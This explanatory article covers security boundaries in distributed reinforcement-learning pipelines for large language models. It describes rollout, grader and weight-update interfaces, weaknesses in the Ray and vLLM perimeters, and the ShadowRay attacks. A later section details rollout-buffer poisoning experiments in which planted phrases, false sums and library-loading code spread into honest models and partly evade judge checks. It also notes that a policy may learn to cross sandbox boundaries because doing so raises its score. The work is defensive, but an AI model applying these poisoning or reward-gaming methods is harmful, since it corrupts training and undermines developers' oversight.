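# Security boundaries inside distributed reinforcement learning pipelines for frontier models

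## How a distributed reinforcement learning run works

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They use it to teach models to reason through problems, write working code and operate software tools.

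Reinforcement learning for the largest models no longer fits on one machine, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) and many ordinary servers. These pass answers, scores and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) to one another for weeks. Incorrect data can enter at each handover, by accident or on purpose. A handover is a trust boundary if the parts on either side should not accept each other's data without checking it.

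### One turn of the cycle

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A cycle starts when the learner, the group of machines that updates the policy, publishes the current weights. Rollout workers load a copy and generate rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with its text, its tool calls and the probability the policy gave to each token it chose.

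Many tasks require the policy to take actions as well as write text. In a programming task, the policy writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) runs it and returns the output, and the policy continues from there. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that a typical software-repair task takes 30 to 50 such turns and a mathematics problem with tools takes fewer than five.

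The finished rollout goes to the grader, which returns a number called the reward. The grader may be a short script that compares the answer with a known one, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should), or a second language model acting as judge. The system in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives zero to an answer that the grader cannot score, but repeats the call if the grader was briefly unavailable, because a broken grader should not count against the policy.

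Scored rollouts go into the rollout buffer. Once the buffer holds enough of them, the learner takes a batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight), updates the weights and publishes the new version, and the cycle repeats.

The buffer holds more than text and a score. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), rollouts are sent as token IDs, each with the version of the policy that produced it and the probability recorded at the time. If they were sent as plain text, the learner would have to tokenize them again, and a different tokenization would silently corrupt the training signal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 256 sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. Its rollout workers also record which experts they used for each token,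 and the learner reuses those choices when it recomputes the rollout, so part of the learner's computation depends on data supplied by the workers.

A separate set of services, the control plane, schedules the jobs, holds the credentials and configures the machines. In some designs the central controller also carries the data. *DISTFLOW* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how all intermediate data in these designs flows through one node, which can run out of memory as the run grows. The DISTFLOW system instead gives each worker its own controller and scales almost linearly to 1,024 GPUs. Beam keeps a central control service but sends only metadata and references through it. The learner's machines fetch their batches by other routes, as the rollout workers do their weights. In a run built like this, no single point carries all the data, so one central check could not cover the run.

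### Why the parts sit on separate machines

Generation and gradient computation put different demands on hardware. A language model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth limits generation speed. The learner already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together, so it needs as much arithmetic throughput as it can get.

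The learner also needs more memory than a rollout worker. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Meta, reports that the learner holds the weights, a set of gradients the same size, and optimizer state (running averages that steer the update) twice that size. Together these take up four times the size of the model, before any working memory. A rollout worker holds one copy of the weights and a cache of the text so far.

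Gao and colleagues found that the best chip for generating rollouts depends on the task. They compared two Nvidia GPUs, the H800, which has far more computing power, and the cheaper H20, which has faster memory. On sets of chips of about equal cost, the H20s finished mathematics rollouts in 49 to 79 percent of the time the H800s took. On a game with many short turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time, because the model has to process a long history at each turn before generating anything.

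Sandboxes run mainly on ordinary processors, and their timing is erratic. In one test by Gao and colleagues, with a small model on 32 GPUs, an average training step took 366 seconds. Generation took 54 percent of that time, training 23 percent and starting sandboxes 15 percent. When sandboxes failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds. Graders, by contrast, sit idle most of the time. Four GPUs reserved for a judge model were busy 7.4 percent of the time on average, so RollArt moved grading to a serverless platform, a shared service that starts machines only when a request arrives. This frees GPUs, but every rollout then has to leave the training cluster to be scored, and the score has to be sent back.

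The division of labour between workers that act and a learner that updates goes back to *IMPALA* (2018), which predates the era of large language models. *IMPALA* already corrected for the lag between the two, and *LlamaRL* names it as the most closely related system.

### Synchronous and asynchronous runs

In a synchronous run, the rollout workers generate a full batch, the learner updates the policy, and the workers load the new weights before generating more rollouts. Every rollout comes from the current policy, which keeps the mathematics simple. The drawback is that the learner must wait for the slowest rollout in each batch.

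Waiting for the slowest rollouts becomes impractical when tasks are long. In Reflection's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2 percent took more than an hour, and about one in five training steps used at least one rollout that had run for over six hours. An asynchronous run generates rollouts and trains the model at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a learner that takes whichever rollouts have finished when it needs a batch, while the rest keep running. The workers pause only to install new weights.

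This usually requires two separate pools of GPUs, and Miles will not start a fully asynchronous run without them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) argues that two pools take more GPUs than smaller teams can spare. It instead alternates a single pool between generation and training, but starts each update as soon as enough rollouts are in and holds new requests until generation resumes. This ran about twice as fast as a synchronous setup.

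The drawback of asynchrony is staleness, the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights the learner holds when it uses that rollout. Systems differ in how much staleness they allow, and RollArt sets a limit, α. If the policy is at version n, any rollout in the buffer must have started under version n − α or later, and the system aborts the rest. Gao and colleagues settled on α = 1. Looser limits, up to 6, shortened a training step by a factor of 1.22 at most, and even α = 2 slowed the model's progress towards its target score late in training.

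Beam has no hard limit. Its tokens were on average five versions old when the learner used them, but new versions come quickly, one after every update. Comparing the two figures is a poor way to judge which run was managed more carefully.

When new weights arrive during a rollout, RollArt stops accepting generation requests, loads the weights on all workers, and rebuilds the cache of each unfinished rollout under the new version before resuming it. Beam's workers switch weights during generation and keep the old cache until the next turn. A single rollout can therefore span several versions, and in Beam the new weights can generate tokens using a cache that old weights computed. No single published version of the policy would reproduce such a rollout exactly, so the workers record a version number for every token.

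### From four scores to an update

A raw reward says little by itself. A score of 1 on an easy task means less than a score of 1 on a task the policy nearly always fails. The learner needs to know whether an answer was better than the policy's usual attempt at the same task, and this difference is the advantage. Older methods trained a second model, the critic, to estimate the usual score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy answers each task several times, and the group serves as its own yardstick:

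A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that task.

Suppose the policy answers one arithmetic problem four times, and the grader gives 1 to the first answer and 0 to the other three. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update pushes up the probability of all the tokens in the first answer, including any clumsy ones, and pushes down the probability of all the tokens in the other three.

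These numbers follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the size of the group when calculating the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the same scores. If all four answers earn the same score, the standard deviation is zero. *OR Else* (2026) sets a small floor on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

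Because each advantage is calculated from the group's mean and standard deviation, one false score can change the advantage of every answer in the group. If one of the three wrong answers is mistakenly scored 1, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.5, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The misscored answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1, the right answer's falls by more than 40 percent, and the advantage of the other two wrong answers falls from −0.58 to −1.

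The second ingredient is the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. If a token had probability 0.20 when the worker sampled it and has 0.25 now, the ratio is 1.25. The ratio corrects for the learner training on tokens sampled from a slightly different model.

It also serves as a brake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipped form that GRPO inherited. For each token the learner maximizes the smaller of two quantities:

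ratio × A, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip function holds the ratio inside a narrow band around 1. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token from the correct answer above raises the total while the token's ratio is below 1.2. At 1.25, the second quantity is the smaller one, fixed at 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a token in a wrong answer, lowering the probability further gains nothing once the ratio has fallen below 0.8. The clip removes only the incentive to go further in the same direction, so if a token from a wrong answer has become more likely, the full incentive to lower its probability remains.

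In a synchronous run, the ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it only when the learner makes several updates from one batch. In an asynchronous run, the ratio differs from 1 from the start. *LlamaRL* uses a different correction for asynchronous runs. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio, which it caps at a constant between 2 and 10, with no lower bound. Unlike a clipped token, a token above the cap still contributes to the update. In Meta's tests, training without any correction was sometimes unstable at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the correction stabilized it. With the correction, an asynchronous run matched a synchronous one on standard mathematics tests. That comparison was run only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence for models fifty times the size.

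The denominator of the ratio is normally whatever probability the rollout worker recorded, and even an untampered record differs slightly from the learner's own calculation. Generation and training use different software, and *MintAct* (2026) notes that the two can disagree numerically even when their weights are nominally identical. Reflection tracked the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was 0.000087 right after a restart, when there was no staleness, and its median over the run was 0.00022. Roughly two fifths of the usual gap was therefore present without any staleness. A check for tampering has to distinguish it from this small, normal disagreement between worker and learner.

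### The scale of current systems

| System | GPUs | Learner and rollout GPUs | Model size | Time for one weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LlamaRL* | 1,024 | 512 and 512 | 405 billion parameters | 2.3 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues (RollArt, production run) | over 3,000 | ratio of 1 to 5 | hundreds of billions | – |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | about 10,500 | 1,920 and 8,576 | 501 billion parameters | 12 seconds |

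The LlamaRL row describes a speed test in which a synchronous baseline took 636 seconds per step and LlamaRL took 59.5 on the same number of GPUs. Part of that gain came from storing the rollout workers' weights as 8-bit numbers. Without 8-bit weights, LlamaRL's best time was 100.5 seconds, still more than six times faster than the baseline.

RollArt's production run lasted a week and trained a model for Qoder, Alibaba's programming assistant. The learner was often idle, waiting for the buffer to fill for up to 62 percent of an iteration. The longest iteration took an hour and a half. Reflection's campaign lasted four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts, with about 110,000 in progress at a time. At that volume, people can read only a tiny sample, so any routine check has to be automatic.

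Rollouts are much smaller than model weights. Gao and colleagues saw at most 5.2 megabytes in a call to the grader, whereas a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Beam takes up about a terabyte. Moving an open model of the 32-billion class between clusters took 9.4 seconds over a specialised link that writes directly into the other machine's memory, and 29.6 seconds over an ordinary network connection. In RollArt's full design, the learner first uploads the weights to a storage server, and the workers collect them from there. The upload took 127 seconds for the same model, but the workers kept generating meanwhile and lost only 9.6 seconds per update. During the upload, some or all of the next policy is on a machine that belongs to neither the learner nor the rollout workers.

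Beam avoids the stopover. Its workers pull new weights straight from the learner's memory and verify them before use.

A third approach is to send only the weight values that have changed. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AREAL-DTE* that fewer than 2 percent of the values changed from one version to the next, once rounded to the 16-bit format that the workers use. For a 30-billion-parameter model, sending only the changes cut the files from about 44.5 gigabytes to between 2.5 and 2.9. The worker gets the right model only if it applies the changes to the right previous version, so it now depends on every earlier update as well as the latest one.

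### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

Computer security distinguishes between the integrity, authenticity and provenance of data such as rollouts and model weights. Data has integrity if nothing has changed it in transit, by accident or on purpose, and authenticity if it comes from the source it names. A rollout that arrives exactly as an impostor sent it has integrity but not authenticity. Provenance is the record of where a sample or a set of weights came from and what has happened to it since.

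Most of the checks use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the function is sound, it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the sender computes a digital signature from the file's hash and a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

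A hash alone shows only that a file matches the hash. An attacker who can replace both the weights on a storage server and the hash published beside them can make the two match. A rollout worker also can't tell from the hash who made the file or whether it is the newest version. If a rollout had a false score before the hash was computed, it will still pass the check. A signature shows which key signed the file, but not whether the key was stolen or whether the machine that used it was running the right software. Attestation is used to check the software, with the hardware itself supplying signed evidence of what it runs.

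## What a trust boundary is and where the boundaries fall

Hashes, signatures and attestation help only if someone has worked out where to apply them. A handover counts as a trust boundary if an adversary or a fault can compromise the sender without also compromising the receiver, and the receiver can do damage by acting on what it gets. The link from the grader to the rollout buffer is a trust boundary because someone who controls only the grader can send false scores, and the learner will train on them.

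Network, machine and process boundaries are easier to find than trust boundaries because an engineer can identify them by inspecting the equipment. A network boundary, usually a firewall, limits which machines can reach one another. A machine boundary is the edge of one computer, and a process boundary lies between two programs on the same computer, where the operating system keeps each program out of the other's memory. To find a trust boundary, the engineer also has to know who controls each part. Two identical rollout workers on separate machines may have no trust boundary between them if the same credentials open both. There can be a trust boundary between the learner and a worker on its private network if the worker runs on rented hardware that another company controls.

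### The interfaces of a run

| Interface | What crosses it | Who could alter it | What harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout worker to buffer | Tokens, recorded probabilities, policy version, expert choices | Whoever runs the worker, or an intruder on the network | The learner trains on text the policy never wrote, or corrects it by the wrong ratio |
| Grader to buffer | A reward for each rollout | Whoever controls the grader, or the policy through the text the grader reads | The update strengthens the wrong behaviour and shifts the advantages of the whole group |
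| Buffer to learner | Batches of scored rollouts | Anyone who can write to the store | Samples disappear, repeat or change after earlier checks have passed |
| Learner to rollout worker | New weights and their version number | Whoever controls the learner, a storage server on the way, or the update command | Workers generate from the wrong model |
| Sandbox to cluster | Tool output, test results, network requests | The policy, the author of the task, or the supplier of software in the sandbox | False observations enter rollouts, or code reaches services it should not |
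| Control plane to every part | Jobs, settings, credentials, commands | Administrators, or anyone with their credentials | Any of the harms above |

NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* describes some of these interfaces in Dynamo, its software for running models across many machines. Rollout requests go through a shared front end, while commands to pause generation or load new weights go straight to each worker. The command interface has no authentication, so NVIDIA tells operators to restrict it to the network of the software that coordinates the run. A failed weight update can also return an HTTP success code, with the error reported only in the response body. A coordinator that checked only the code would count the worker as updated while it kept generating with old weights.

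A rollout request in Dynamo can also include an address where the worker should upload bulky records, such as token probabilities and expert choices. The worker accepts any destination and writes there with its own permissions, so NVIDIA classes the address as trusted control input, which no untrusted caller should be able to set. On the map, this field belongs with commands, though it can look like ordinary rollout data.

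The control plane has the widest reach because it distributes credentials. Many rollout workers generate text with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and many runs use Ray, an open-source framework, to start and coordinate work across a cluster. According to vLLM's *Security* page, vLLM under Ray copies the coordinating process's environment variables to every worker, apart from a short list of exceptions. These variables often hold access keys, so keys meant only for the coordinator end up on machines that also handle model output unless the operator excludes them by name.

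### Who might tamper with a run

An outside intruder starts with no legitimate access and has to find an exposed service or a stolen password. The control plane is the obvious target because controlling it gives access to the rest of the pipeline.

A supplier of computing power physically controls the machines, so it could read the weights out of memory, alter results, or save money by running a cheaper model than the one it promised. This problem is worst for open networks that accept rollouts from volunteers' computers, because the operator may not know who owns a worker.

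Operators willingly install outside software as dependencies, so a compromised dependency runs inside the cluster with full permissions. vLLM accepts plugins that add web routes, and a plugin can silently replace a built-in route. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without verifying them, and some of these formats can carry executable code. PyTorch, the library that does the numerical work in many training runs, shares a cache between its everyday builds that someone could corrupt. Its *Security Policy* therefore requires release builds to start from scratch, on machines allocated for that build and given up afterwards.

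An insider is a person or software agent that misuses legitimate access. Passwords and tokens do not stop insiders, because insiders have valid ones. For example, ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with its model training.

The model in training has no account on the cluster, but other programs read the text it writes and sandboxes run the code it writes. By default, vLLM's optional code tool runs model-written code in a container without network isolation, and according to vLLM, the code may be able to reach internal services. If an action that crosses a boundary also raises the score, training makes that action more likely, whether or not the model planned it. After a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code.

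### The argument for a guarded perimeter

The common frameworks for distributed training treat traffic inside the perimeter as needing no checks, on the assumption that only trusted machines are inside and that they send honest data. If that assumption held, most of these boundaries would be unimportant.

PyTorch's features for passing data between machines have no authorization step, send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere, and run the work they receive. The project says that it omits authorization and encryption for performance reasons and that the features are for internal communication only. vLLM builds on these features and tells operators to put its machines on an isolated network. Ray's *Security* page says that Ray needs a safe network and trusted code, and that isolation must be enforced outside the cluster. vLLM treats a Ray cluster as a single trust domain,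 in which anyone who can run code on any machine is as trusted as the coordinating process.

A slow check at every weight update would leave thousands of GPUs waiting, which is a serious reason to omit checks. But Reflection's workers verify new weights at that scale, so the need for speed does not rule out every check.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, made a different case in November 2023, after security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. It had fixed four, but in *Update on Ray CVEs*, Anyscale (2023) declined to call the fifth, the lack of authentication, a vulnerability or even a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit. Anyscale argued that anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard can already run code by design, so a flaw that lets them do so adds no privilege. The company also feared that users would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect their networks.

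The argument about privilege is sound for people who are entitled to use the cluster, but it doesn't settle whether everyone who can reach the cluster should count as entitled. The worry about false confidence is a prediction about user behavior, and later attacks on Ray clusters gave some evidence about it.

Once a project has documented the perimeter assumption, its maintainers can also use it to close reports. Debian, which distributes PyTorch, marks a reported flaw in PyTorch's distributed features as a non-issue in *CVE-2024-48063* because the features are documented as internal. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's maintainers left a flaw in an older multi-machine engine unfixed because the fix was invasive and the engine was already off by default. They recommended a secure network instead. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but an operator who combines these programs may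 be left with the firewall as the only control.

### Keeping untrusted machines out

Attacks on Ray tested the claim that only trusted machines are inside the trust boundary. Ray's job interface lacked authentication, a flaw listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2023-48022. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still labels the entry "disputed" and gives the vendor's position that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. According to VentureBeat, disputed flaws like this don't show up in security scans, so teams could scan exposed clusters and find nothing wrong.

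In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported a campaign against exposed clusters, which it named ShadowRay. The attacks had begun seven months earlier, before the flaw had a CVE entry. According to The Record, Oligo found hundreds of compromised GPU clusters. The attackers were using them to mine cryptocurrency and could also reach passwords, keys and other credentials. The day after the campaign became news, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) offered a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. The company warned that the tool could miss an open port if the network was configured in an unusual way.

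A second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, followed in November 2025. Oligo Security found that the attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from one exposed cluster to the next. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

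The rise is less certain than it looks. The internet-scanning company Censys counted only 315 affected hosts in the same month as Oligo's first report (*March 28, 2024*, 2024), so the total depends heavily on the counting method. An exposed server may also be a large training cluster or one developer's test machine. Even by the lower count, operators of hundreds of hosts had broken the one rule that Ray's security depended on, and Ray had no built-in login that they could have mistakenly relied on.

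Mining cryptocurrency steals computing power without changing the model, but the same access would have let an intruder change rewards or weights in any training run on the cluster, because Ray lets anyone who can submit a job run arbitrary code there. The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that perimeters fail, though they provide only weak evidence about how often intruders use that access to alter a model.

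Ray added authentication in version 2.52.0. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) writes that every component checks incoming requests for a token, a secret string that the whole cluster shares. Saglam calls the feature opt-out, but VulnCheck lists version 2.52.0 as insecure by default because the check was off unless the operator turned it on. According to Ray, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters.

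The token keeps out anyone who can reach the cluster but does not have the secret. It does not expire, and it is sent in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Because the grader, the workers and the learner all hold the same token, it cannot show which of them sent a message. In the terms of the previous section, it provides authenticity only for the cluster as a whole. Ray's documentation describes the token as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement for it.

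An untrusted party can also get in through a machine that belongs inside the boundary. Before version 2.52.0 of Ray, a web page open in a developer's browser could send commands to any Ray cluster the browser could reach. A firewall that lets in traffic from the developer's computer also lets in those commands. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw by properly checking where browser requests come from. Anyscale also recommended turning on token authentication, because a hostile page cannot read the token. In August, Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited.

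Careful operators can be mistaken about where their perimeter is. One vLLM interface for passing cached data between machines was meant for a private network, and the operator could give it a private address. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that, because of PyTorch's default behaviour, the underlying service listened on every network connection the machine had, whatever address the operator had set.

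### Trusting what trusted machines send

Even if the firewall works and every machine inside it belongs there, the perimeter argument holds only if those machines send correct data. Hardware can return wrong results without raising an error, and a trusted machine can pass on false data unchanged. For example, a rollout worker that accurately reports a sandbox's output will also report a false test result if the sandbox produces one.

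A cluster treated as one trust domain is only as secure as its weakest machine. An intruder who takes over one rollout worker gets whatever credentials the coordinator copied there, and can send commands that other machines accept because they come from inside the cluster.

*Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard set of commands for updating a model's weights. They prepare a worker, send it the weights in one or more parts, and finish the update. An operator can set a key that vLLM requires for ordinary requests, but vLLM lists the commands that set up a transfer and update the weights among those that don't need it. Anyone who can reach the server could use them to change how the model behaves.

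Hao and colleagues add that the web versions of these commands work only in vLLM's development mode. The security page warns operators never to turn that mode on in production, partly because it also lets callers run arbitrary commands on the engine. SkyRL, the training framework in Hao and colleagues' demonstration, communicates with its workers over the web interface. To follow both documents, a team would have to send its weights through the engine's internal interface or decide that a training cluster is not production.

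These arguments can be read as a case for smaller perimeters. Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation, because Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster, and vLLM recommends a separate instance for each customer. Separate clusters help only if they are actually isolated from each other. Google Cloud describes how to separate several Ray clusters within one cluster of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, but warns that this is sufficient only for trusted code and teams that trust each other with their data.

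Smaller perimeters limit how far an intruder gets, but a reinforcement learning run still has to send rollouts, rewards and weights across them. A firewall between the sandboxes and the learner can block every connection except the one that delivers results, but it cannot tell a true result from a false one. The documents that argue for perimeters state their assumptions openly, and a run does need a guarded network, but it also needs checks on its internal data.

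### What OpenAI disclosed in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a June 2024 post, described how the company protected its training clusters at the time. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Kubernetes managed the workloads. OpenAI considered unreleased model weights the most important thing to protect, and most of the controls it described were meant to stop theft.

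OpenAI's network blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Each workload had only the permissions it needed. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the machine's operating system. Access to stored weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. A tool built on GPT-4 suggested narrow roles for staff who requested access, and people reviewed its suggestions. An outside security company had tried to break in as a test. OpenAI withheld details of how it detected intruders.

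Some of these controls also protect integrity. Changes to the infrastructure code needed approval from several people, and automated checks restored the expected configuration, usually several times a day. That makes it harder for one person to reconfigure a run unnoticed. But the post described no checks on rollouts, rewards or weight updates as they pass between parts of a run. Blocking outgoing traffic would not help against a false reward, because the harm happens inside the cluster.

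The post is partial and dated, and OpenAI may well have had controls it did not publish. It does show that by 2024 a leading laboratory was using identity checks, limited permissions and joint approval inside the perimeter, rather than relying on a firewall alone.

### Where the boundaries come apart

Smaller teams often run the learner and the rollout workers on the same GPUs. Hao and colleagues describe a way to transfer weights in this arrangement through shared memory, so that they never cross a network. The learner and a rollout worker are still separate processes, but whether there is a trust boundary between them depends on how the operator runs them. If both use the same account, an intruder who controls one can probably control the other, and signing the weights between them would add little protection. Ray's token check exempts some traffic within a machine for a similar reason.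 Its documentation assumes that a local machine has one user or that Ray's operator trusts everyone on it.

The learner and worker therefore count as one part, and the weight handover between them doesn't cross a trust boundary. Tool output and rewards that reach this part from elsewhere still do. Because the worker handles text from sandboxes throughout the run, a flaw in it now exposes the learner as well. Separate accounts with strict permissions would partly restore the boundary between them.

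**Rollouts on rented serving GPUs.** Demand for rollouts rises and falls, which makes rented capacity attractive. Gao and colleagues, for example, raised use of the grading GPUs to 88 percent by adopting serverless grading. Suppose a laboratory, for similar reasons, rents GPUs from a company that also serves other customers' models, and connects to them over an encrypted private link. The network boundary now includes the rented machines, but the trust boundary runs between them and the learner. Encryption protects the rollouts in transit, but it doesn't stop the supplier from altering them before they are sent.

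A laboratory that uses a supplier's shared vLLM server is also exposed to the supplier's other customers, because vLLM does not isolate customers who share a server process, and their requests use the same caches. If two callers give different images the same identifier, the server can silently use the first caller's image for both. Even without an attack, a rollout could then contain the policy's answer to an image that was never part of its task. A dedicated instance removes the exposure to other customers, but the laboratory must still trust the supplier.

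A trust boundary can run between a service and the model output it reads. For example, a grader often has to extract an answer from the policy's text before scoring it. The policy generates this text, and training pushes the policy towards text that scores well. The grader's program should therefore treat the message's contents as untrusted, even if the grader and the rollout worker both run the right software on the laboratory's own machines and share a well-guarded network. A signature from the rollout worker would confirm only that the worker sent the message.

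The risk depends on what the receiving program does with the text. It is low if the program only compares a number with a known answer, but high if the program runs the text as code or unpacks it from a format that can contain programs. For the same reason, PyTorch recommends safetensors, a restrictive format, as the safest choice for weight files and warns users never to load untrusted files with its protections against loading code turned off.

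## False or poisoned samples in the rollout buffer

The learner trains on whatever it draws from the rollout buffer. A poisoned sample is a rollout that someone has written or altered so that training on it moves the policy towards behaviour they want. An adversary can also falsify the reward, but a poisoned sample can still have an accurate score, because the harm is in the text.

### Poisoned, corrupted, stale and bad samples

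Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 6. A rollout that answers 92 is a bad sample, but such samples are necessary for training because the grader gives them 0 and the update makes the mistake less likely. A rollout that answers 102 but comes from weights six updates old is stale. Its version number shows its age, and the probability ratio partly corrects for the staleness. If a hardware fault garbles some tokens on the way to the buffer, the sample is corrupted, and a hash computed at the worker would expose the change.

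A poisoned sample might also have the answer 102, a recent version number and a matching hash. The hash would match because an adversary added a sentence to the worked solution before the worker computed the hash.

Poisoning differs from corruption in being intentional. The learner cannot detect intent, but it can detect some of the consequences. Accidental damage is random and usually lowers the score, since garbled reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so the update makes similar outputs less likely. An adversary chooses changes that keep the score high and repeats them, so their effects accumulate across updates.

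### Why ungraded text gets reinforced

Graders for mathematics and code check only a small part of each rollout, such as the final answer or what a program returns. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rollout is graded correct, training reinforces any irrelevant sentence in it as much as the reasoning, and the policy becomes more likely to write that sentence again.

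The effect can outlast the sample. Once the policy has picked up the sentence, honest workers start to generate it in their own rollouts. Those rollouts also score well if the answers are right, so training reinforces the sentence without any more poisoned samples. The clip limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, but each batch starts from the policy the last one produced, so the changes can add up.

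An adversary's share of the samples can also differ from its influence on the update. Suppose an adversary wrote three answers in a group of 12, all correct, and the policy wrote the other nine, three of them correct. Half the answers score 1, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1. The adversary wrote a quarter of the samples but half of the answers that the update reinforces.

### Poisoning through shared answers

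In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this weakness in decentralised reinforcement learning, where several parties each train their own copy of a model and share the answers they generate. Each party scores the shared answers with the same grader and updates its own model. The work comes from the University of Neuchâtel and Gensyn, a company that builds a network of this kind.

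In the main tests, one of the four participants was dishonest and supplied a quarter of the answers. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, one for mathematics and one for programming. Each batch contained 32 tasks with 12 answers per task. The dishonest participant had access to correct solutions and submitted them with something added or changed. Blagoev and colleagues measured how often the honest participants' models produced the planted behaviour on their own, averaged over five repeats.

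| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models | With a token-probability check | With a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the working | Almost 100 percent of answers within 40 updates | Stopped | Stopped |
| A false sum | About 90 percent | Not stopped | Faded after about 50 updates |
| Program code that loads an outside library | Over 50 percent | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

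The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. The team retested two of the attacks without giving participants the reference answers, and this made little difference.

How participants divided the tasks mattered more. When they all answered the same tasks, each group mixed answers from everyone, and the attack failed once the dishonest share was very low. When each participant chose its own tasks, a lower dishonest share hardly weakened the attack, because the dishonest participant wrote every answer in its groups, leaving no honest answers for comparison.

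The token-probability check requires all participants to hold the same weights. Each participant runs an incoming answer through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 most likely at that point, the range from which honest participants sample. This rejects irrelevant phrases, but a wrong digit in a sum often passes because it is among those 50 tokens. *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's own summary of the work, reports that the check detected roughly 20 percent of false sums. The check could not detect the long answers because the model itself had generated them.

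In the other defence, a separate 14-billion-parameter model read each answer and set the reward to zero if the answer looked malicious. In a side test, this judge let through 1.54 percent of the false sums and 3.75 percent of the inserted phrases. It also rejected about a quarter of the sound solutions taken from the dataset. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 rollouts carried the inserted phrase, the judge would reject about 960 of them along with about 25,000 sound ones, so fewer than 4 percent of its rejections would be correct.

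When a good answer is falsely rejected, it gets a reward of zero, so the update pushes the policy away from it as it would from a wrong answer. Discarding rejected rollouts would avoid this but lose a quarter of the best training data. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96 percent of the sound solutions but also 37 percent of the inserted phrases.

The paper reports that the judge stopped the code attack completely, but Gensyn writes that the team did not use the judge successfully on code because code is hard to assess. The table's result for the code attack is therefore doubtful. None of the attacks was designed to evade either defence, and Blagoev and colleagues expect that an adversary could write text that misleads the judge.

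### What changes in a closed cluster

Several conditions of these experiments do not apply to a laboratory that runs its own cluster. Its scheduler assigns the tasks, so a dishonest worker cannot choose favorable ones. There is a single policy and a single learner, and no outside participants update their own copies. The learner already computes the probability of every token for the probability ratio, so checking for wildly improbable tokens adds almost no compute. The check needs some tolerance for stale samples, and it is weaker than a proof that a given model produced the text.

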